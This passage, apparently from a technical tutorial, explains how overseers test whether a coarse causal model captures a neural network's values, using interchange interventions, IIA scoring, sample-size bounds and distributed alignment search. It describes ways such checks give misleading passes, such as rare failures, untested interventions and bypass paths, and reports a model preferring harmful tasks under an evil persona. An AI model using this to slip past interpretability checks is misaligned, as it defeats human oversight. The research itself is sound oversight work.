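Action 0 is best in the fine model, but action 1 is best in the coarse one. (The paper's text lists action 0 as the coarse optimum, but action 1 is optimal by its numbers.) The abstraction is exact because the coarse model predicts the right probability of each coarse reward under both actions. But the mix of rewards inside the merged cell depends on the action. The reward of 1.1 makes up 58% of the cell under action 0 and 18% under action 1.

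Replacing the coarse rewards of 0 and 1 with better numbers doesn't correct the choice. Action 1 has the higher probability of the top reward, 1.2, so any coarse values that rank that reward above the merged cell will favour action 1. If the merged cell is assigned its midpoint, 1.05, and the other cell 1.2, the coarse expected rewards are 1.1175 for action 1 and 1.11 for the other action. Both are within 0.02 of the fine values, but the action with the higher coarse value is still the wrong one. The loss is small in this case, at 0.015, but the agent would incur it with every choice.

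Zennaro and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the abstraction map swaps the labels of both the actions and the rewards. The model is symmetric, so the abstraction is still exact, but it matches an action worth 0.62 with one worth 0.38. Requiring the map to preserve the order of rewards rules out this counterexample but not the example in the table.

They also give a sufficient condition, based on two quantities, for the best action to stay best under abstraction. The first is the largest distance, over all actions, between the coarse model's reward distribution and the distribution obtained by coarsening the fine model's rewards, which is zero for an exact abstraction. The second is the largest distance between the fine rewards and their coarsened version, which measures how much the merging itself changes the rewards. Expected rewards in the two models differ by at most the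 sum of these quantities, so the best action stays best if the sum is less than half the gap between its expected reward and that of the next best action.

In the table, the gap is 0.015, so the sum would have to be below 0.0075. We calculate that the second quantity is about 0.039, even with the improved values of 1.05 and 1.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so coarse models that fail it may still be useful. In a simulated advertising problem based on data from Adobe, Zennaro and colleagues found that transferring information from the fine model worked better than learning the coarse problem from scratch.

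### Choosing a value readout

So far we have taken *u* as given. Some systems, such as reward models, compute an explicit value. A language model usually doesn't, so the overseer has to choose a measurement to stand for the objective.

The log odds of a choice are the easiest measure of preference to obtain. Buchanan and Foster (2026) give an economic justification for using them in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They ask a model to choose between options by producing a single token, such as "A" or "B". The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and picks tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(logit / *T*), where the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. This is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each logit and picking the largest total. Economists describe human choices the same way, with utilities in place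 of logits, but they have to infer the utilities, whereas researchers can read an open model's logits directly.

The log odds of A over B are the difference between their logits, divided by *T*. To test whether *u* is constant on a cell, a researcher could compare each state in the cell with the same alternative. If two states have different log odds, they also have different utilities on this measure.

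Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios and found that the strength of a preference was less stable than its direction. The models ranked portfolios consistently and avoided ones that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different position in the menu could change its measured value, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change the strength of preference between the first two. Log odds are therefore better evidence about rankings than about exact values. An overseer who uses them to look for differences within a cell should keep the menu the same and average over positions, because the format may otherwise produce differences unrelated to the states.

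A second approach is to fit a utility function to many choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fit improved with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

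A fitted utility can predict a model's choices well without driving the rest of its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred the work done with an added explicit appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. These utilities would be the wrong readout for an overseer who cares how hard a model works toward an outcome.

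A third option is to look for the value inside the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict fitted utilities from the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictions correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at about 0.87 and 0.94, respectively. When Gemma chose between two tasks, they also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Reversing the sign shifted how often Gemma chose a given task between about 1% and 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

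We think this is the most promising of these readouts for causal abstraction, because researchers can measure it on a single input and have evidence that it affects choices. But the probe also separates true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader than preference. Researchers also have to measure it downstream of the intervention. If the readout came from an earlier layer, changing the state could not affect it, and the claim would pass whether or not it was true. Fitted utilities are harder to use because a researcher would need to hold each internal state in place over many choices.

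### Whether there is one objective to carry

The more basic objection is that a language model may have no single objective for these readouts to measure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to make pairwise comparisons. In a set of moral dilemmas about a runaway car, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single noisy ordering.

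This doesn't prove that models have several sets of values. Two of the four tasks were factual, and some models needed several orderings even to compare city populations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ordering. The statistical test also rules out only a single ordering with the same noise for every option. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise differ between options, which could explain some of the inconsistencies but not a true cycle like the one above. Chawla and colleagues say that their orderings describe behaviour and don't imply a mechanism.

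Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence about exact values in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a user and asked what that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the user indifferent between two offers. No single assignment of dollar values reproduced both kinds of answers. Two reasonable ways of asking for a value can therefore give different numbers, but the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results don't show that the models' own objectives are inconsistent.

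The objective can also depend on the role a model is playing. Gilg and colleagues' readout scored benign tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when they prompted Gemma to adopt an evil persona. They found no clear sign of preferences common to all personas.

If a network has several objectives, averaging them can hide differences between states in the same cell. Suppose one objective gives the genuine diamond 1 and the replica 0.2, another gives them 0.2 and 1, and each governs half of the network's choices. The average readout is 0.6 for both states, so it is constant on "occupied" even though neither objective is. If a new prompt made the first objective govern every choice, any single value for "occupied" would be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the two states. If every objective is constant on cells, every weighted average of them is too. An overseer should therefore test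 the readout separately under each persona or type of prompt that matters, instead of pooling the results.

Even if the network has no objective, the positive result still shows that, on the listed interventions, the coarse variable summarizes everything about the fine states that affects whatever readout the overseer put in the coarse model. Causal abstraction can't establish whether that readout should be called the network's objective.

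## Running interchange interventions and scoring the agreement

The vault claim took only three rows to check because the network's state had only three values. A real network's activations can take too many values to list, and most combinations of them never occur. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which run the network on one input, the base, while replacing part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input, the source.

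### The procedure

1. Fix the coarse model, including how its inputs and outputs correspond to the network's.
2. Choose a location in the network, meaning the activations that supposedly hold the coarse variable.
3. Draw a base input and a source input.
4. Predict the result from the coarse model. Run it on the source and note the value of the coarse variable, then run it on the base with the variable set to that value.
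5. Patch the network. Run it on the source and record the activations at the location, then run it on the base, overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish the computation.
6. Compare the network's output with the prediction.
7. Repeat with new pairs of inputs.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the patched system as in a counterfactual state. The chosen location has the value it would have on the source input, while everything that doesn't depend on that location still reflects the base input.

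The first two steps determine the abstraction map for the internal states, so nobody has to write it down. Geiger and colleagues assign each internal state the value that the coarse model computes for the input that produced that state. Activations recorded on an input with a replica in the vault therefore count as "occupied". If two inputs produce identical activations but different coarse values, no such map exists and the claim fails at that location.

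### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, proposed summarizing the comparisons as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the coarse model give the same output. With *N* possible inputs, there are *N*² ordered pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*, and

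IIA = (1/*N*²) Σ 1[network's output for (*b*, *s*) = coarse model's output for (*b*, *s*)],

where the sum runs over all pairs and the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

If the base and source are the same input, the patch writes back the activations that were already there, so the comparison is between the two models' ordinary outputs. If a researcher only pairs inputs with themselves, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the coarse model agree. When the coarse model always gives the right answer, that share is the network's ordinary accuracy.

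The same paper gives an example of a small network for which the two scores differ. The network should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It computes two intermediate values, *h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where true is 1 and false is 0, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible input pairs. The coarse model has one variable for whether the first input is true, aligned with *h*₁, and another for whether the second input is true, aligned with *h*₂.

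Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and *h*₁ is patched. In the coarse model, the first variable is true from the source and the second is true from the base, so the prediction is "true". In the network, *h*₁ is 0.45 and *h*₂ is 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the output is "false". Each coarse variable has 16 pairs, and 3 fail for each variable, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. A single training step that penalized such mismatches raised the score to 100% without changing any of the ordinary answers.

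If IIA is 100% over all pairs, causal abstraction holds exactly for the states that some input produces. For lower scores, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) equates IIA with approximate abstraction on average, a relation that holds by degrees.

Trying all pairs quickly becomes impractical, and for a language model researchers can only sample them. Geiger and colleagues work through a task whose input is four shapes, each one of three kinds. That gives only 81 inputs, but 6,561 pairs for each coarse variable, and 531,441 combinations when two variables take their values from two different sources.

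### The vault, scored twice

Suppose the overseer draws the base and the source independently from the vault's ordinary inputs and patches the network's entire three-valued state. The patch replaces everything that affects the output, so the result depends only on the source. To score the value readout as well as the camera prediction, the overseer assigns 1 to "occupied" and 0 to "empty".

| State on the source input | Share of runs | Camera prediction: network / coarse model | Value: network / coarse model |
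|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine diamond | 90% | object / object | 1 / 1 |
| Replica | 2% | object / object | **0.2 / 1** |
| Empty vault | 8% | no object / no object | 0 / 0 |
| **IIA** | | **100%** | **98%** |

Both columns use the same network, location and pairs. "Occupied" is a perfect summary when scored on the camera prediction, but when scored on the value readout it fails 2% of the time, always with a replica as the source.

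The coarse variable is wrong about every replica, but IIA is still 98% because replicas are rare. That score would look excellent in most published work. IIA also doesn't measure the size of a failure, so it would still be 98% if the network valued replicas at −50 instead of 0.2.

### Choices that change the score

A reported IIA depends on which output the researcher compares and how close a match has to be. Suppose the overseer values "occupied" at its ordinary average of about 0.983 instead of 1. If only exact matches count, the value score drops to 8%, because only the empty vaults match, although the value for genuine diamonds is off by only 0.017. A tolerance of 0.02 restores the score to 98%. A tolerance of 0.8 raises it to 100%, because it counts a replica's value as close enough to a genuine diamond's.

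Geiger and colleagues generalize these choices in a definition with three parts: a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that reduces the similarity scores to one number. IIA uses exact agreement on the output and takes the average. An overseer could instead measure the absolute difference in value. With "occupied" at 1, the average difference in the vault is 0.016 and the largest is 0.8. An earlier definition by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern uses the largest difference, which doesn't shrink when the bad cases are rare.

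The choice of pairs matters just as much. In the vault, two random inputs have the same coarse value 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Patching a location that has no effect would leave the base's camera prediction unchanged, which is correct for all of those pairs, so a useless location would score 85%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early study of the language model BERT, avoided this problem by calculating success rates only from interventions that change the output label, where a useless location would score 0%.

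That filter has its own drawback for the vault. It removes every pair in which a replica replaces a genuine diamond, because the coarse model predicts no change for those pairs, and this raises the value score to 98.9%. Drawing the three kinds of source equally often would instead lower the score to 67%, and leaving out replicas would raise it to 100%. Swaps that keep the coarse value fixed are a separate test, described later.

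Researchers also have to decide whether to include inputs that the network gets wrong. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested a hypothesis about how the language model Alpaca solves a task. The highest IIA across all the locations tried was 0.86. The score rose when the researchers used only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answered wrongly, it dropped significantly but stayed far above zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right output when it answers wrongly. IIA can therefore be higher or lower than accuracy.

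The agreement score also depends on how much of the state is swapped. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with smaller versions of itself, which served as the coarse models. One of them kept only half of a layer's 512 units, the 256 with the most variable activations. When each of these units had a 10% chance of taking its activation from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, but at a 50% chance they agreed only 68.9% of the time. The choice of measure also began to matter at the 50% setting. In a separate comparison, fidelity was 0.674 when the test required only the same digit as output, and 0.578 when it compared the full output probabilities.

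The 99.0% and 68.9% scores measure different things, so neither is the true score. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak interventions to strong ones. For an overseer, the relevant distribution is the one the network will face when the coarse preferences are in use, which may be quite different from the ordinary one.

### Two inputs that are always equal

The score doesn't reflect interventions that nobody tries. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a minimal example. A fine causal model has two inputs that are always equal, and only the first affects the output. In a coarse model, the output depends on a single input, which is matched to the fine model's irrelevant second input. The coarse model still passes the test, because the post's version of the test requires each intervention on an intermediate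 coarse variable to have some implementation in the fine model that gives the matching result, and such implementations exist.

If the two inputs are later allowed to differ, the coarse model gives wrong predictions. Its explanation was wrong from the start, but no permitted input could reveal this. Patching in only the second input, from a source where it has the other value, would reveal the error, because the coarse model predicts a change but the output stays the same. A test confined to ordinary inputs excludes this patch because it creates a combination of inputs that never occurs.

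One commenter suggested adding an explicit condition, *x*₁ = *x*₂, to the coarse model. The post's author replied that this would be enough for correct predictions but wouldn't make the coarse model a good explanation of the mechanism. Another commenter showed that for any coarse model and any finite set of inputs on which it passes, there is a fine model that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the abstraction on a new one. The author agreed and said that researchers need assumptions to rule out such cases.

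We think we should attach the condition anyway, so that an overseer knows when to stop relying on the result. If the vault's test inputs contained no replicas, "occupied" and "genuine" would be equal on every run, and the value score would be 100%. The accurate report would then be that "occupied" carries the network's values as long as every object in the vault is a genuine diamond.

### Fifty networks with similar accuracy

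In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same kind of ambiguity. Each image contains three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one, and the network must classify the selected digit as large or small. The networks reduce each digit to a single bit, so in most of them the location of each coarse variable is known in advance. It remains open whether a bit depends on the digit's shape, its colour, or some combination of the two.

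On the ordinary images, large digits are always red and small ones always green, so the effects of shape and colour can't be told apart. The researchers audited 50 networks, then edited one or two properties of an image and compared the networks' answers with those of the intended coarse model, in which every bit depends on shape. An edit could recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size.

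| Networks | Number | Accuracy on ordinary images | Edits the intended model mispredicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with colour always matching size | 5 | 100.0% | 52% |
| Trained with colour matching 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Trained with colour matching 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
| Trained to follow randomly assigned rules | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
| Built so that the output bypasses the pointer's bit | 10 | 100.0% | 52% |

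The 52% in the first row applies only to the five networks, out of 50, that learned to read colour. (The ten bypass networks happen to have the same figure.) The five colour-reading networks had perfect accuracy on ordinary images, while the networks that the intended model describes best had the lowest. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more ordinary images wouldn't help, because any coarse model an auditor infers from them will mispredict at least 36% of these edits for some network that fits the same observations.

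Interventions settle the question if the right explanation is among those the auditor considers. Four possible rules for each of three bits give 64 candidate coarse models. The researchers' method repeatedly runs the easiest intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, then discards those whose predictions were wrong. With image edits, it never needed more than six interventions to determine a network's response to every edit of one or two properties. Across all the settings tested, the candidates included a correct explanation in 53,496 runs, and the method reached the right conclusion in every one.

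In the bypass networks, no candidate is right. The pointer's bit encodes the pointer's size, and is correct for 99.0% of digits in the "wrong" colour, so a probe would find the intended variable there. But the output doesn't use this bit, because the network reads the pointer a second time through a separate path.

All 64 candidates predict that flipping the bit switches which digit the network selects, but flipping it leaves the output unchanged. Because every candidate makes the same prediction, the method never tests it directly. It sometimes flips the bit while testing another digit, and then wrongly attributes the unchanged output to that digit. When the researchers allowed up to two changes, including changes to the bits, every conclusion about these networks was wrong. Twenty additional interventions chosen at random exposed 93% of the errors. An overseer who selects tests to decide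 between favoured hypotheses should therefore also run some chosen without regard to those hypotheses.

### How many runs are enough

A score based on sampled pairs is an estimate of the score over the whole distribution. For a test whose size is fixed in advance, Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the runs are independent and that each one scores between 0 and 1. To get within a margin ε of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

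*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. A margin of 0.05 needs only 738, because the number of runs grows with the square of the precision.

The bound is conservative because it holds even when scores vary as much as possible. If the true score is 98%, the standard normal approximation gives the same margin with about 750 runs. Much smaller tests can miss rare failures. In the vault, 100 runs have a 13% chance of including no replica as a source, in which case the measured value score would be 100%.

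Both calculations assume that the researcher chose the number of runs beforehand. In practice, people check the results after 100 runs, then after 500, and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score at one preset sample size, but each extra check adds another chance to stop when the interval misses it.

A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval for every sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true score. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error, δ, among the sample sizes, allowing 6δ/(π²*n*²) at size *n*. These amounts add up to δ, so the researcher may stop at any time. The intervals are wider, however, and by this formula a margin of 0.01 requires about 139,400 runs, more than seven times as many as before.

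In a second version, for each possible value *m* of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each run in a game that would be fair if *m* were correct. The chance of ever reaching 20 units in a fair game is at most 5%, so the researcher can reject any *m* for which the gambler reaches 20. When the results vary little, the researcher can reject wrong values quickly.

In the digit experiment with a 10% chance of swapping, this method needed 64 runs to establish that the 256-unit network's fidelity was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler sequence. With a 50% chance, none of the reduced networks reached 90%, and the best estimate was 68.9%.

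Asiaee also tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the activations of a few attention heads (components that move information between words) from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. This measure, called recovery, was used instead of IIA. Sets of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the preference. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 0.07 with the simpler sequence and 0.005 with betting. The betting method established a recovery of at least 95% for the 13 heads after 357 runs, which the simpler sequence couldn't do in 2,000.

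### Searching for failures without biasing the score

If, after finding a few failures, we sample more interventions like them, a plain average will underestimate the score. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing a share 1 − α of the interventions from the original distribution and a share α from one aimed at failures. Each result is then multiplied by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture.

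Suppose an overseer of the vault draws half the sources as usual and makes the other half replicas. Replicas are now 51% of sources instead of 2%, so each one gets a weight of 0.02/0.51, or about 0.039. The raw failure rate is 51%, but the weighted rate is 0.51 × 0.039, or 2%. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), here 2, which prevents a few runs from dominating the estimate. The overseer can change which sources to target as results come in, as long as they make each choice before seeing the result it applies to.

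The reweighted score is unbiased, but it doesn't necessarily require fewer runs. In Asiaee's comparison on the digit network, ordinary sampling took a median of 1,217 runs to confirm a fidelity of at least 90%, while sampling that followed past failures took 3,800. Even to show that a poor coarse model fell below 70%, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 runs and the failure-following method took 118, though with only five repetitions of each, that difference could be chance. The better reason to seek out failures is to learn what they have in common, which in the vault would lead the overseer to the replicas.

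Trying many locations and reporting the best one also biases the score, because the best result probably owes something to chance. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of locations. For 100 locations and a margin of 0.01, Hoeffding's bound then requires about 41,500 runs at each. Choosing the location on one set of pairs and scoring it on a fresh set takes fewer runs. The bias is a greater concern when a search procedure chooses among infinitely many directions in the activations.

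## Finding the variable inside the network with distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention targets a specific location, but nobody knows in advance where a trained network represents a coarse variable. The variable rarely has its own activations, because networks tend to spread concepts across shared ones. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions instead of individual activations. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, so swapping a state along one direction can change every activation a little.

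### Two neurons that share two variables

The paper illustrates the problem with another network that checks whether two inputs are both true, again coded as 1. It has two neurons, units that each hold one activation:

- *h*₁ = cos 20° · *x*₁ − sin 20° · *x*₂ ≈ 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
- *h*₂ = sin 20° · *x*₁ + cos 20° · *x*₂ ≈ 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network adds the two activations and a bias of −1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. It is right on all four inputs. On (1, 1), for example, the result is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08.

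The coarse model again has one variable for each input. Suppose we match its first variable with *h*₁, and copy *h*₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The coarse model predicts "true", because the first variable is now true and the second already was. In the network, *h*₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 but *h*₂ stays at 0.94, so the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

By our calculation, this is the only one of the 16 pairs that fails for this variable, so its IIA is 93.75%. A researcher could easily conclude that the coarse model is a good approximation with a small flaw. In fact it is exactly right, and only the choice of coordinates is wrong. The two activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and undoing the rotation recovers them:

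- *y*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *x*₁
- *y*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ = *x*₂

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying *y*₁ from the source turns the base into (1, 1). Rotating back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is 0.08, or "true", as the coarse model predicted. All the other pairs also match the coarse model's predictions.

### Learning the rotation

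Here we could read the rotation off the weights. In a larger network we can't, so DAS learns it. Let *h*_b and *h*_s be the activations at the chosen location on the base and the source, each a list of *d* numbers. Let *R* be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and possibly reflects) such lists without changing any lengths or angles. DAS repeats these steps:

1. Rotate both lists, giving *R h*_b and *R h*_s.
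2. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
3. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the network and finish the run on the base input.
4. Compare the network's output with the coarse model's prediction. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the predicted answer a high probability.
5. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to lower the loss.

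DAS keeps the network's weights and the coarse model fixed and changes only the rotation *R*, which sets the directions in which the researcher looks for the variable. In an earlier example, by contrast, a training step raised IIA by changing the network to match the coarse model. DAS minimizes cross-entropy instead of maximizing IIA directly because IIA counts matches, and a small change in *R* usually leaves that count the same. Researchers then report IIA for the finished rotation.

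In practice, only the *k* swapped directions matter. If they are the columns of a matrix *A*, the patched state is

*h*_b + *A A*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b),

so everything at right angles to those directions keeps its base value. Several coarse variables can each have their own directions, provided that these are at right angles, and a researcher can then set each variable from a different source.

### Comparing comparisons

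The original experiment used a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers represented each object by a random list of numbers and trained a three-layer network until it made no mistakes, even on objects it had not seen in training.

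They compared three coarse models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. The second has only one intermediate variable, which records whether the first pair is equal. The third stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step.

| Intermediate variables in the coarse model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute-force search, layer 1 | Nearest neuron-aligned solution, layer 1 |
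|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Equality of the first pair | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The table gives the best IIA for each case, and chance is about 0.5. The brute-force search tried many blocks of neighbouring neurons for each variable. The nearest neuron-aligned solution starts from the rotation that DAS learned and replaces its directions with the closest single neurons. For the equality of both pairs, this solution scored higher than the brute-force search, which had therefore missed better sets of neurons.

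DAS finds both equalities in the first layer, but its scores are near chance by the third. By then the network has probably combined the two comparisons into an answer, so neither is left to swap. So failing to find a variable in one location doesn't rule it out elsewhere. The identity model fails in every layer, which suggests that DAS doesn't fit every model it is given. But the researchers scored each rotation on the same pairs they used to learn it, and they reported the best of three runs.

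### From small networks to Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose *k*. With 1,024 activations there are 1,024 possible values, each needing its own search. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns *k* together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate *i* a swapping weight of

σ((*i* − *b*) / β) · σ((*b*′ − *i*) / β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *b* and *b*′ are learned boundaries. The weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. A large β makes the edges gradual, so gradient descent can move them. The method lowers β during training until almost every coordinate is either fully swapped or left alone, and it rounds the weights to 0 or 1 for scoring.

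The researchers applied this to Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. Each of their four coarse models would solve the task perfectly:

| Coarse variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
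| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

A score of 0.72 is unimpressive compared with the score of a random rotation. The first two models do much better, and the top score even exceeds Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. "Above the lower bound" also illustrates a coarse variable well, since one of its cells contains every price above the bound. The experiment compared only the yes or no answers, so we can't tell from it whether Alpaca is equally confident about all the prices in that cell.

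The two comparisons appeared most clearly around layer 10, shortly after the price in the text, and later at the final token. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and the network keeps a separate list of activations for each.) The variables needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. The directions also carried over to new settings. The researchers learned them for prices between $5.49 and $8.49, where IIA was 0.94, and IIA was 0.95 for prices between $2.51 and $5.51 without retraining. IIA was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

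A failed search is harder to interpret. The researcher may not have thought of the right coarse model, or the network may represent the variable in a way that no set of directions captures. Gradient descent can also miss the best solution.

### Benchmarks and newer search methods

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that DAS gave the best results overall. The methods competing with DAS start from a ready-made list of features and learn only which ones to swap. One task uses multiple-choice questions with four lettered options, and one coarse variable is the position of the right option. For the model Gemma-2-2B, average IIA across layers was 77% with DAS, 63% with a selection of neurons and 44% with whole-state patching, which copies everything at the location. Whole-state patching does badly because it also copies the option's letter, which should sometimes stay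 the same. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts, did no better than plain neurons.

In an open competition on the same benchmark, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that this raised average IIA from 58% to 70% for the variable that stores a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B. It helped only a little on multiple-choice questions and not at all for the carried digit in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network, a problem we take up in the next section.

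*HyperDAS* (2025) makes the search easier by using a second network to choose the tokens at which to intervene. It set a new record on the benchmark that includes the city questions, using a separate model for each of the five kinds of entity. A single model for all five scored 4.0% lower.

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) locate the coarse variables in the network without gradient descent. For each variable, they record how swapping it changes the coarse model's output over a set of input pairs. They do the same for each candidate site in the network, then pair variables with sites that have similar effects using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. They then combine the best-matching sites and use separate input pairs to tune how many to include and how strongly to swap them.

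On a new network for hierarchical equality, *PLOT* reached an average IIA of 99.3% using plain neurons, with no rotation. DAS reached 99.7% but took 184 seconds instead of 4. This seems to contradict the founding experiment, where neuron-aligned solutions did poorly, but *PLOT* can scale the change to each neuron and may push an activation beyond its value on the source input. We take this to mean that a few neurons can be enough to control a variable, which is a weaker claim than saying they contain it.

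On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, a full DAS search took about 510 minutes and averaged 89.6%. When Chang and colleagues used *PLOT* to choose the layer and then ran DAS there, the search took 25 minutes and averaged 87.5%.

Both methods still need a coarse model that a computer can run. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. Suppose the right option is second in the base question and fourth in the source question. After the swap, the network should choose the label of the fourth option in the base question. The training target comes from the network's own probabilities on the source question, even if its answer there is wrong.

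With equal data and training budgets, this method and DAS performed about equally on multiple-choice questions, but DAS did better on the city questions. The new method was most useful for school science questions, which nobody can write a short algorithm to answer. In 111 test pairs, Gemma-2-2B had answered the source question wrongly. After a swap, it gave the source's wrong answer in 85.9% of these pairs if the researchers had trained on the network's own probabilities, and in 72.1% if they had trained on correct answers. This gap is a reason to be wary of training on correct labels when an overseer wants to know what the network has concluded.

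### Choosing a location, a size and training pairs

Researchers often narrow down the variable's location with whole-state patching. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) found that patching the full stop at the end of a sentence had a large effect, and then ran DAS there. Patching first takes little compute, but it can miss places where the network stores the variable alongside others, where DAS has the greatest advantage. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead ran DAS at every candidate layer and token. A high score for the answer itself at the last layer's final token is uninformative, because the output is computed directly from that state, so copying the state must copy the answer.

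The number of dimensions varies widely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* used one dimension for each variable with two values, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) did the same for grammatical features. *MIB* used 16 for the position of the right option, an eighth of the available dimensions for facts about cities, and half of them for the answer's letter. Swapping too few dimensions may miss part of the variable, while swapping too many also transfers other information. At *k* = *d*, the swap becomes whole-state patching.

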